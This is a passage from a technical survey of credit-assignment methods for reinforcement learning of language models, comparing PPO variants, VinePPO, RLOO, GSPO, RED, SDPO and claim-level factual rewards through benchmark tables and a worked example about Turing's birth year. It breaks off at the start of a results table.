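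They tested the changes on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens:

| Method | AIME problems solved in one attempt (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| PPO with value pretraining | 29.4 |
| PPO with value pretraining and decoupled GAE | 41.9 |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the repaired PPO solved 48.8% of AIME problems and GRPO solved 38.9%. The two scored almost the same on science questions and programming. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the size of PPO's lead is uncertain.

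The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of $\lambda = 1$ for the value network. The version without decoupled GAE has exactly the same AIME score as a run with $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, which suggests they are the same run. If so, the last two rows of the table show the benefit of a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. With $\lambda$ fixed at 1 for the value network, the AIME score was 29.4% with a policy $\lambda$ of 1, 41.9% with 0.99, and 41.3% with 0.95.

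Yuan and colleagues argue that any value function can be used in the policy update without adding bias. This holds at $\lambda = 1$, where the value function is only a baseline. At $\lambda = 0.95$, its predictions replace part of the future reward, so errors in them can bias the update. Their own explanation for the shortened responses describes such a bias.

### Sampling fresh continuations

A language model can continue any partial text, so training can estimate a value directly instead of predicting it. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, stop at intermediate points in a response, have the current policy write $K$ new endings from each, and average their scores:

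$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k),$$

where $\eta_k$ is the response with its $k$th new ending. The extra endings are only for measuring values, and the update uses just the original response. To save computation, VinePPO divides each response into reasoning steps, often a line or a sentence, and gives all tokens in a step the same advantage.

In one of the paper's examples, the model is given $f(x) = 2x - 3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5 - 4x$, and has to find $g(4)$. It should find the $x$ for which $f(x) = 4$, but it proposes to calculate $f(4)$ instead, and the estimated chance of success falls by 0.6. The remaining steps have advantages of zero because the attempt has already failed. Across the problems the researchers examined, most steps had little or no effect on the chance of success.

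VinePPO normally uses nine endings at each point. If each ending has a 0.5 chance of being scored correct, an estimate has a standard error of about 0.17, and the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.24. This noise may have affected another of the paper's examples, in which the model adds 2 to a fraction and two routine, correct lines of algebra have advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. A single estimate that was too low by chance, at the point between the two lines, would produce both numbers.

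Even so, the sampled estimates were much better than those of PPO's value network. Kazemnejad and colleagues obtained near-exact values for comparison by sampling 256 endings from each point. The value network's predictions explained 70–90% of the variation in these values, a good fit by the usual measure, but for most of training it did hardly better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. It could distinguish easy situations from hard ones, but PPO requires comparing choices within the same situation. The network also became less accurate later in a response, while the sampled estimates became more accurate.

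The extra sampling made each training step slower. For the 1.1-billion-parameter model RhoMath, the average step on MATH, a set of competition problems, took 380 seconds instead of PPO's 80. For the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath, it took 583 seconds instead of 312. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for RhoMath and two thirds of the time for DeepSeekMath, because it needed far fewer steps. It also reached higher final accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested, both on MATH and on the easier school problems of GSM8K. Increasing the number of endings from one to three and then nine improved accuracy each time. All of these responses had at most 1,024 tokens, and longer responses would increase both the number of points and the length of each ending.

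### Treating the whole response as one action

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF doesn't need to estimate values for partial texts. The reward model scores only complete responses, and nothing outside the model intervenes between the prompt and the score, so training can treat the whole response as one action.

Value functions became popular in games and robotics, where a policy often starts random and its updates are very noisy. A pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this keeps the noise low enough to tolerate, whereas an inaccurate value network adds bias. In their experiments, the reward fell steadily as GAE's $\lambda$ decreased from 1, and removing PPO's clipping did no harm.

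They recommend RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which samples $k$ responses to each prompt and compares each with the average of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1} \sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

If three of four answers about Turing are clean and score 1, each of them has an advantage of 1/3 and the flawed answer has −1. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, as in GRPO.

The researchers trained two models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and about helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 judged how often the trained models' responses beat reference responses. "Policy gradient" here treats each token as an action and uses a learned baseline with $\lambda = 1$. REINFORCE treats the whole response as one action and uses the average of past rewards as its baseline.

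| Win rate (%) | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia-6.9B | Dialogue, Llama-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The comparison between REINFORCE and the policy gradient is the most direct test of whether modelling partial texts helps. REINFORCE, which treats the whole text as a single action, is ahead by 0.3 to 3.0 points each time, so modelling partial texts brought no benefit. PPO's larger deficit may have another cause. In the dialogue experiment with Llama, its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, while RLOO's averaged about 60. Yuan and colleagues later traced similar shortening to a poorly initialised value network, but *Back to Basics* does not test that explanation.

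The experiments covered a narrow range of conditions. The models had a context of 512 tokens, and average response lengths in the Llama dialogue experiment ranged from 16.5 to 104.4 tokens across methods. The rewards measured general preference, and the researchers did not measure hallucination.

Later work on longer responses partly supports their view. Ordinary PPO did far worse than GRPO on AIME, so a bad value network can be worse than none. The near-chance rankings that Kazemnejad and colleagues found may explain why simpler methods match PPO so often. But both the repaired value network and VinePPO's sampled values outperformed GRPO on mathematics. Treating a response as one action does not change the goal of training, but accurate values for partial texts can reduce the number of responses needed to reach it, and they seem to help more when responses are long.

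The evidence on $\lambda$ fits this pattern. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 worked best in *Back to Basics* and in the PPO runs of Kazemnejad and colleagues, where responses had at most about 1,000 tokens. Yuan and colleagues got better results from lower settings, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens and a pretrained value network. The studies also used different models and tasks, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

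### Two meanings of "token-level"

"Token-level" and "sequence-level" can also describe the probability ratio in the update, which is separate from where the reward attaches. PPO and GRPO compare each token's new probability with its old one. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) makes one comparison for the whole response. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, define the ratio as

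$$s_i(\theta) = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $i$. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO clips this number, so it keeps or excludes a response as a whole.

The difference can matter for the flawed Turing answer. Suppose earlier updates from the same rollouts have halved the probability of "11" and left the other 99 tokens unchanged. GRPO with $\epsilon = 0.2$ stops lowering the probability of "11", because its ratio of 0.5 is below the limit of 0.8. But it continues to penalise the other tokens, even though almost none of them contributed to the error. In GSPO, the ratio for the whole response is $0.5^{1/100}$, or about 0.993. This is below the lower limit of 0.9997 used in the paper's experiments, so GSPO excludes the whole answer from the update.

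Neither ratio measures which tokens caused the error, only how far the policy has moved. The choice of ratio and the choice of advantage can be combined freely:

| | A ratio for each token | One ratio for the response |
|---|---|---|
| One advantage for the response | GRPO | GSPO |
| An advantage for each token | PPO | GSPO-token |

Zheng and colleagues propose a variant, GSPO-token, for cases where the advantage needs to vary between tokens. It could be used with a separate penalty on the year. If every token has the same advantage, GSPO-token is equivalent to GSPO. On the first update after sampling, the choice of ratio makes no difference.

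Zheng and colleagues argue that the ratio should cover the whole response because the reward does. In their experiments on mathematics and programming, GSPO trained a Qwen3 model more stably and efficiently than GRPO. The model is a mixture of experts, so it activates only some of its parts for each token. About 10% of the activated parts changed after each update, which caused large swings in the token ratios.

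*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared versions of GSPO with and without the ratio used as a weight to correct for the change in policy. Both versions kept the clipping. Their learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that the benefit comes from excluding whole responses rather than from the correction.

*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that a shared ratio obscures the credit due to individual tokens, and *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticises GSPO for not distinguishing between segments of a response. These objections partly confuse weighting tokens differently with identifying which tokens affected the score. GRPO's token ratios give tokens different weights, but every token in a response has the same advantage, so GRPO does not identify the responsible tokens either.

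### Longer reasoning and tool use

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. Episodes have typically become much longer over this line of work. Answers to school mathematics problems have about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on AIME. Agents, models that take repeated actions with tools such as search engines, often produce more than 100,000 tokens over 10 to 100 or more turns. In one programming setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

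GRPO gives all of this text the same advantage. If an agent makes a wrong tool call on its third turn, dozens of correct later actions share the penalty. Zhang estimates that with 100 turns and a right-or-wrong reward, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is about 100 times lower than with a single turn. This is a rough scaling argument, not a measurement, but it agrees with the growth in noise for longer responses.

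With agents, training also has to find the turn that mattered before it can find the tokens within that turn. Suppose an agent writing about Turing opens a page with the misprinted year on turn 3 and copies the year into its answer on turn 20. The expected final score could drop at turn 3 if the agent usually trusts the first page it opens, or at turn 20 if it usually checks a second source. Which turn gets the blame therefore depends on what the current policy tends to do next, and can change during training.

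Sampling fresh continuations is harder when the agent uses tools, because feeding the earlier text back to the model does not restore a web page that has since changed or a file that the agent has deleted. Zhang warns that even without tools, the model's internal state may differ slightly after the text is fed back in. He recommends repeating identical branches to measure the resulting noise.

Zhang proves with a small example that logs alone may not be enough to determine whether an action helped. In the example, an agent uses an encyclopedia or a biography depending on which site is online, and it always finds the right year. The log does not record the outages. It would look the same if the encyclopedia would also have worked on the days the agent used the biography, or if the biography would also have worked on the days it used the encyclopedia. The average effect of choosing the biography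 could therefore be positive or negative, and no amount of similar data would show which.

### From mathematics to factual claims

The evidence for the repaired PPO, VinePPO and GSPO comes mainly from mathematics problems, with some tests on programming and science questions. None of these studies measured hallucination, and factual text differs from these tasks in ways that affect the value estimates.

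Checking a factual answer takes much more computation than checking a mathematical one. A program can simply compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, but a factual answer needs a claim-checking pipeline. Suppose VinePPO trained on eight answers about Turing, each with six sentences, and sampled nine endings at each of the five points between sentences. That would create 360 additional answers to check for one prompt. Even at EAVer's rate of about 3 searches per response, checking them would take more than 1,000 searches. Storing the verdicts on repeated claims would reduce this number.

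The type of score also matters more for a biography, which can contain several unrelated errors, than for a mathematics problem, which usually has one final answer. Under an all-or-nothing score, the expected score is already close to 0 after the wrong year, "1911", so a second false claim receives almost no penalty. A graded score avoids this. If the score is the share of six claims that are true, and each is true with probability 0.9, the wrong year lowers the expected score from 0.90 to 0.75, and a second error lowers it by another 0.15. With nine endings at each point and independent claims, the standard error of each difference is about 0.06, so drops of this size would usually be detectable.

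Value estimates could even tie an omission to a particular token. Suppose a rubric requires the answer to mention the earlier Polish work on Enigma, and the model sometimes adds this in a last sentence. If the model ends a response without it, the value drops at the token that ends the text, because the model can no longer add it. But if the model never mentions the Polish work, the expected score is low from the start and doesn't drop at the end, so no token is penalised for the omission.

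## Dividing one score among the tokens

When a reward model scores a complete response, it also computes much information about the response's parts. Several methods use this information to divide the score among the tokens, which takes far less computation than sampling new endings or checking facts at every point. Their main limitation is that they can't locate errors the reward model fails to detect. For example, if the model gives the Turing answer the same score with 1911 as with 1912, dividing that score can't show that the year is wrong.

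### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards at intermediate steps can teach a model the wrong behaviour. A small bonus for every date in a biography, for example, would encourage it to fill the text with dates. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a type of extra reward that avoids this problem, called potential-based shaping. It uses a potential $\Phi$, which can be any function that gives each state a number, and adds the following to the reward at step $t$:

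$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, but work on text generation usually sets it to 1. In that case, almost all the extra rewards in a response cancel out:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

If every finished response has a potential of 0, the sum is $-\Phi(s_1)$, which depends only on the prompt. An answer that outscored another by 0.3 still outscores it by 0.3, and the policy with the highest expected reward stays the same. The bonus for dates fails this test because its total grows with the number of dates.

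Shaping also leaves the exact advantages unchanged. It lowers the expected future reward from state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$ whichever token comes next, so the differences between tokens stay the same. It can therefore help only when training relies on rough estimates of the advantages, as PPO does.

Methods that redistribute a delayed reward over earlier steps began with RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2018). RUDDER relies on the fact that two decision problems have the same best policies if they differ only in how they spread the reward over the steps and every policy has the same expected total reward in both.

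### Scoring the text after every token

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, redistribute the score of an ordinary reward model without retraining it. The model reads the response once and forms an internal representation of the text up to each token. Normally, its final layer converts only the last of these representations into a score. RED converts all of them and rewards each token for the change:

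$$\tilde r_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{<t}).$$

The rewards add up to $R(x,y) - R(x,\varnothing)$, where the second term is the score of the prompt alone. RED is potential-based shaping with the score of the text so far as the potential, so it is guaranteed not to change which policy is best.

The table shows some invented scores for the sentence "Turing was born in 1911." from three possible reward models, treating the sentence as the whole response:

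| Text so far | Recognises the wrong year | Cannot tell 1911 from 1912 | Marks down unfinished text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turing was born in" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "Turing was born in 19" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| "Turing was born in 1911" | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| "Turing was born in 1911." | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

With the model that detects the wrong year, the token "11" receives −0.40 and the full stop receives 0, which is the ideal result. With the model that does not distinguish between the years, "11" receives +0.05, and "12" would too. The model that scores unfinished text lower gives "11" a bonus of 0.10 and the full stop a bonus of 0.20, because each makes the sentence look more complete.

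Yuan and colleagues found this last fault in value networks copied from reward models. Its effect on RED depends on the training algorithm. RED's rewards from any token to the end add up to the final score minus the score of the text before that token. If the algorithm uses this whole sum, a misjudged fragment's score is just a poor baseline. With generalised advantage estimation and $\lambda$ below 1, the false bonuses can bias the update unless the value network learns to offset them.

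If the value network predicts 0 everywhere, RED gives exactly the advantages that PPO would compute from the undivided score using a copy of the reward model as its value network. PPO with that kind of value network failed on long mathematical reasoning, so RED could have the same problem on long responses.

Li and colleagues tested RED with PPO on general questions from the Nectar dataset and on summaries of Reddit posts. They measured the average reward and had GPT-4 compare each trained model's responses with the model's responses before reinforcement learning. "Net wins" in the table is the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

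| Task and model | Reward: PPO | Reward: PPO with RED | Net wins: PPO | Net wins: PPO with RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, LLaMA-7B | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA3-8B | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA-7B | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA3-8B | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

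RED raised the reward in all six comparisons, but GPT-4 evaluations showed a large improvement in only three. For LLaMA3 on questions, the reward rose by 1.66 while net wins hardly changed. RED can make a policy better at earning the reward, but whether the policy's answers improve depends on the reward model.

The theorem about the best policy also doesn't predict where a particular training run will end up. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Combined with RLOO, RED raised LLaMA-7B's helpfulness score from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%.

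### Dividing the score by attention

Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score using the reward model's attention weights. These weights set how much each token contributes when the network forms its representation of the text. The method takes the weights in the last layer at the position where the model predicts the score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention units and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. If token $t$ has weight $\alpha_t$, its reward is

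$$r_t = \alpha_t\, R(x, y).$$

All the weights are positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. Suppose the Turing answer scores 0.6 because it is mostly good, and 40% of the attention falls on the wrong year. The year then receives +0.24, the largest reward in the response, before PPO subtracts its value network's prediction. If the answer scores −0.6, the true claims receive penalties too. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but note that a mixture of good and bad parts tends to bring the total closer to 0, which reduces the effect.

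They also present their method as potential-based shaping and conclude that it leaves the best policy unchanged. But the potential in their proof is not a function of the text so far, because it uses the score and attention weights of the finished response, which later tokens can change. The conclusion still follows from RUDDER's condition, because the token rewards add up to the original score.

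Even so, PPO may not move towards that policy. It updates each token's probability using only the rewards from that token onwards, which works if earlier rewards are already fixed. Here, a late token can change the rewards of all the tokens before it, and the update leaves out this effect. If 80% of the attention falls on text before the wrong year, at most 20% of the score counts towards the update for the year.

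Chan and colleagues compared attention with ordinary RLHF and with splitting the score equally among the tokens. The numbers are average rewards during training:

| Task and model | Attention | Single final reward | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 8.32 | 7.21 | 6.60 |
| Summaries, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA-7B | 6.55 | 5.78 | 6.44 |

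In dialogue, equal shares produced most of the improvement despite giving no information about which tokens mattered. When the researchers forced the film reviews to be longer, training often became unstable with a single final reward but remained stable with equal shares. This is probably because spreading the reward keeps it from fading before it reaches early tokens. Similarly, when Li and colleagues added random noise to RED's token rewards and adjusted the last one to preserve the total, PPO still did better than with a single final reward.

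Attention worked less well for Li and colleagues. On Nectar questions, LLaMA-7B reached an average reward of −0.43 with attention-based rewards, compared with 1.46 with ordinary PPO. They suggest that attention weights do not reliably show what determined the score. A model can attend strongly to the year to work out what the sentence is about without checking whether the year is right.

### Estimating what happens without each token

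A more direct way to measure a token's influence is to remove it and see how the score changes. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, a paper from the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, replace a token's embedding, the vector that represents it in the network's input, with that of a meaningless padding token. If $E$ contains all the embeddings and $e_\varnothing$ is the padding vector, the influence of token $i$ is

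$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} R(E)^\top (e_i - e_\varnothing).$$

The exact version would need a separate run of the reward model for every token. The approximation uses the gradient, which shows how the score responds to small changes in each token's embedding. One forward and one backward pass are enough for all the tokens. But replacing a whole word is a large change, so the approximation may be inaccurate.

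Wu and colleagues then turn the influences into rewards:

$$r_i = R + \omega R\, \frac{e^{I_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{I_j}},$$

with $\omega = 0.6$ by default. They state that the rewards add up to the original score, but in this formula the sum is $(N+\omega)R$. The method adds these rewards, multiplied by a weight, to GRPO's usual advantages, so training pursues a mixture of two goals. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the best policy is unchanged, and the formula does not guarantee it.

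The formula also limits how much a wrong token's reward can differ from the others. With 100 tokens of equal influence, each receives $R$ plus only $0.006R$. A token that lowers the score gets a smaller share, but its reward still has the same sign as $R$. If $R$ is negative, the most harmful token therefore receives the smallest penalty.

In the experiments, $R$ came from a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.0% on mathematics tests when trained only on final answers, 50.6% with the process scores added, and 53.8% with the token rewards. The 53.8% result used integrated gradients, which combine gradients from several points between the padding vector and the real one. The simpler approximation reached 52.6%. Using the end-of-text token instead of padding reduced the 53.8% to 50.3%, slightly below the 50.6% reached without token rewards,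 so the gain depends heavily on the choice of empty token. The paper also reports gains on code and on problems with images, but these tasks do not test whether the method can find factual errors.

### Learning rewards for tokens and sentences

Another approach is to train the reward model to score smaller units from the start. Yang and colleagues give every token a learned reward between 0 and 1 and combine these into a score for each response. They adjust the token rewards until the combined scores match a ranking of complete responses. Because the policy's writing changes during training, they also retrain the reward model periodically in the first half.

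Summing the token rewards favours long texts, since every additional token can only increase the total. Averaging them removes this bias but can hide a small error. If 98 tokens of the Turing answer have rewards of 0.9 and the two tokens of the year have 0.1, the average is 0.884, compared with 0.9 for a flawless answer. Yang and colleagues also offer smooth versions of the maximum and minimum. The minimum suits factual errors better, because one low token reward can lower the score of the whole response.

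As with total rewards, matching a ranking does not guarantee that the penalty falls on the right tokens. Training on pairs that differ only in the year would help, because the text before the year is identical and cannot explain the preference.

Later work by the same group assigned rewards to short segments of text instead of single tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained this way scored 49.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, compared with 36.6 when trained with whole-response rewards.

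*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single token often has too little meaning to score. Its model scores the text at the end of each sentence, calculates the change in score from the previous sentence and combines these changes using learned weights. The model is trained on preferences between whole responses, but it also learns to score partial responses because those scores affect the result. If all the weights were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave an ordinary reward model.

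On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the sentence-level model was right 80.7% of the time. The whole-response model reached 78.0% and the token-level one 76.4%. Qiu and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2-3B with each type of reward and had another language model compare the answers. The table shows how often the policy trained on sentence rewards won:

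| Competing policy | Win rate (%) | Win rate adjusted for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 79.1 | 62.0 |
| Whole-response reward | 58.5 | 51.4 |
| Token rewards | 53.4 | 62.8 |
| Whole-response model scoring partial texts | 76.5 | 59.5 |
| Sentence-level model, with one total at the end | 55.8 | 53.4 |

The fourth row shows a policy trained with RED's idea applied to sentences. It lost almost as often as the policy trained without reinforcement learning, although the same reward model worked much better when it scored only complete responses. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on complete responses makes errors on incomplete ones. Li and colleagues' better results may be due to PPO's value network, which can learn to offset such errors. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm had no value network, and RED's gains in reward on Nectar were also much smaller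 with RLOO, which has none either.

The last row is the cleanest test of finer rewards because it compares two ways of delivering scores from the same reward model. After the adjustment for length, rewarding each sentence scored only 3.4 points above an even split.

None of these learned rewards is guaranteed to have the same best policy as the original whole-text score. Each replaces that score with a new one, which is only as accurate as what the model learned from the preferences.

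### Turning written feedback into a token signal

A written correction contains more information than a score. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, convert it into a signal for each token with a method called SDPO. The model first answers normally. It then receives feedback $f$ and recalculates the probabilities of the tokens it has already written, without generating a new answer. The advantage of a token is

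$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Suppose the model gives "11" a probability of 0.25 and "12" a probability of 0.75. When its context also states that Turing was born in 1912, the probabilities become 0.01 and 0.98. The advantage of "11" is then about −3.2 and that of "12" is about +0.27. Tokens whose probabilities do not change have an advantage of 0. SDPO compares many possible tokens at each position, so it can raise the probability of "12" even though the model wrote "11".

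On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% after training with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. The feedback included error messages and failed tests. Where the environment only marked answers right or wrong, SDPO used a successful answer from the same group as feedback for the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged about 70% accuracy across two models and GRPO about 67%, although GRPO did better on some of the tasks.

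Part of SDPO's gain over GRPO comes from the extra information in the feedback. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged all the token advantages in a response into one number, SDPO still outperformed GRPO, but keeping a separate advantage for each token worked better. SDPO depends on how well the model uses feedback. It helped small Qwen3 models only a little and did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

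Specific criticism seems to work best. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, compared a step-by-step critique of the model's reasoning with a reference solution. The critique led to accuracy 5.27 points higher than the reference solution and 16.11 points higher than GRPO, and its signal fell mainly on the tokens where the reasoning failed. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) uses less information. The model rereads its attempt knowing only whether the result was right, and the signal still concentrates on a small share of the tokens. This could help with errors that a model can recognise afterwards, such as GPT-4's false factors. But if the model does not know Turing's birth year, learning that its answer was wrong does not show it which claim to change.

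SDPO may change which policy is best. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that its advantages are biased with respect to the expected reward, because they measure how the model responds to feedback rather than the reward. Feedback that is misleading, or that the model misinterprets, can therefore train the model towards lower reward.

Applying the method to factual errors would be straightforward. *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs* (2026) includes an example in which feedback corrects the model's answer from 40 to 42, and a claim-checking pipeline could correct Turing's birth year in the same way. There appears to be no published test of the method on hallucination in long answers, and its success on code may not carry over. An error message often reveals a mistake that the model can learn to avoid in other programs, while a corrected birth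 year teaches it one fact. The model is also confident when it sees the feedback because it has just read the answer. Training it to match that confidence without the feedback could make it more willing to state dates it does not know.

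## Rewarding sentences and claims after checking them

If a reward model cannot distinguish 1911 from 1912, dividing its score among the tokens will not put the penalty on a wrong year. A claim-checking pipeline can catch the error because it compares each claim with evidence. Several training methods therefore check the parts of a response separately and reward each part. This makes the reward dense, but the checks still begin only after the model has finished the response.

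### A reward model for each kind of error

An early version of this idea relied on human annotators. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had a small language model, T5-large, answer questions using passages supplied with them. Annotators marked three kinds of error in the answers, and the researchers trained a reward model for each kind:

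| Error | Unit | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

They chose these units because two annotators seldom marked exactly the same words but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error. The first two reward models read the complete answer and give each unit +1 if it has no errors and −1 if it does. PPO receives this number, multiplied by the weight, at the unit's last token. Missing information has no position in the text, so its reward comes at the end of the answer.

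Suppose each of the six claims about Turing has its own sentence. The factual reward is then +0.5 for each of the five correct sentences and −0.5 for the one with the wrong year. Adding another true sentence raises the total by 0.5, as much as deleting the false one. The relevance reward is meant to discourage such padding, but an irrelevant true sentence without commas or semicolons loses only 0.3, for a net gain of 0.2. Even so, without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages and its answers became 76% longer.

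For comparison, Wu and colleagues had the same annotators choose between pairs of complete answers, and trained a single reward model on these preferences. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question. The factual reward model classified 74.9% of sentences as free of factual errors before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after training on preferences and 81.6% after training on the three separate rewards, averaged over three runs. This measure favours the last policy, which the factual reward model helped to train, but human annotators ranked the three policies in the same order. For overall quality, they preferred answers from the policy trained on separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and from the one trained on preferences in 24.5%, with no preference in the rest.

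This comparison changes more than where the reward is applied. The preference model picked the better of two answers only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while the factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly. Part of the improvement may therefore come from asking annotators clearer questions.

A second experiment, on toxic language, separates the two effects better. An existing toxicity detector scored the text before and after each sentence, and the reward for the sentence was the fall in toxicity. These rewards add up to the detector's score for the complete text, apart from a constant, so they differ from a single final reward only in timing. The toxicity measure fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. The outputs had at most 48 tokens, so delaying the reward mattered even in very short texts.

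### Turning checked statements into token rewards

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, replaced the annotators with a claim-checking pipeline. Their method, RLFH, also has no separate reward model, because the policy checks its own responses. It works in six steps:

1. The policy answers a question.
2. It splits the answer into sentences and extracts the factual statements from each.
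3. It compares each statement with retrieved Wikipedia passages and labels it correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. "Vague" means that the passages do not settle the matter.
4. It rates how informative each statement is for the question, from 1 to 5.
5. A program converts the labels into rewards and attaches them to tokens.
6. PPO updates the policy.

(The prompt printed in the paper offers only the labels correct, vague and wrong, so it is unclear how the hedged labels arise.)

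A statement with truth label $k$ and informativeness $m$ receives the reward

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(k)\, |g(m)|,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are tables of numbers set by hand. For Llama-3.1-8B, $f$ is 0.2 for a correct statement, −1.8 for a vague one and −2.2 for a wrong one. The function $g$ runs from −0.1 for a useless statement to 1.2 for one that answers the question. Errors in important statements therefore cost more. A hedge helps very little, since a hedged wrong statement still has an $f$ of −2.0. Unverifiable statements cost nearly as much as false ones, which could matter a good deal, because searches often leave a claim unsettled.

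Each sentence also receives a reward for the information in its $N$ statements:

$$r_{\text{info}} = \beta \log\Big(\mu + \max\big(\epsilon, \textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(m_i)\big)\Big),$$

with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 1.2$, $\mu = 1$ and $\epsilon = -0.9$. The purpose is to stop the model from refusing to answer or writing very little.

Suppose "Turing was born in 1911" is a standalone sentence with an informativeness of 4, for which $g$ is 1. Its truth reward is −2.2 and its information reward is $1.2 \log 2 \approx 0.83$, so the total is −1.37. With the right year, the total is $0.2 + 0.83 = 1.03$. If leaving the sentence out earns 0, stating a year has the higher expected reward when the model has more than a 57% chance of being right. The penalties for Qwen2.5-7B are milder, which lowers the threshold to about 40%.

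The second formula rewards information whether or not it is true, which softens the penalty for errors. It also applies the logarithm to each sentence separately, so six such statements score about 5.0 in six sentences but only 2.3 in one. This encourages the model to write short sentences with one fact each.

To attach the truth reward to a token, the program finds the longest common subsequence of the statement and its sentence, which is the longest series of characters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the sentence is "Turing, a mathematician, was born in 1911", the statement "Turing was born in 1911" matches once the program skips the middle. The reward goes to the token where the match ends, which is the last token of the year. Rewording the sentence can move the reward. In "In 1911, Turing was born in London", the longest match for the same statement would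 probably end at "born in", several words after the incorrect year.

PPO then credits each token with the rewards from that token onwards. The penalty for 1911 therefore does not reach the true claims that follow it, which is a clear improvement on giving every token the same advantage. It can still reach earlier tokens, which is partly useful. For example, if the model goes on to give Turing's age at death as 42, some of the penalty for the wrong age can reach the wrong year.

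### How much finer rewards add

Wen and colleagues trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They tested the same feedback delivered at the end of the response, at the end of each sentence, and at the end of each statement. The score in the table is FactScore without a length penalty, averaged over HotpotQA, biographies and another set of questions. The other columns give the average number of correct facts.

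| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B: score | HotpotQA facts | Biography facts | Llama-3.1-8B: score | HotpotQA facts | Biography facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
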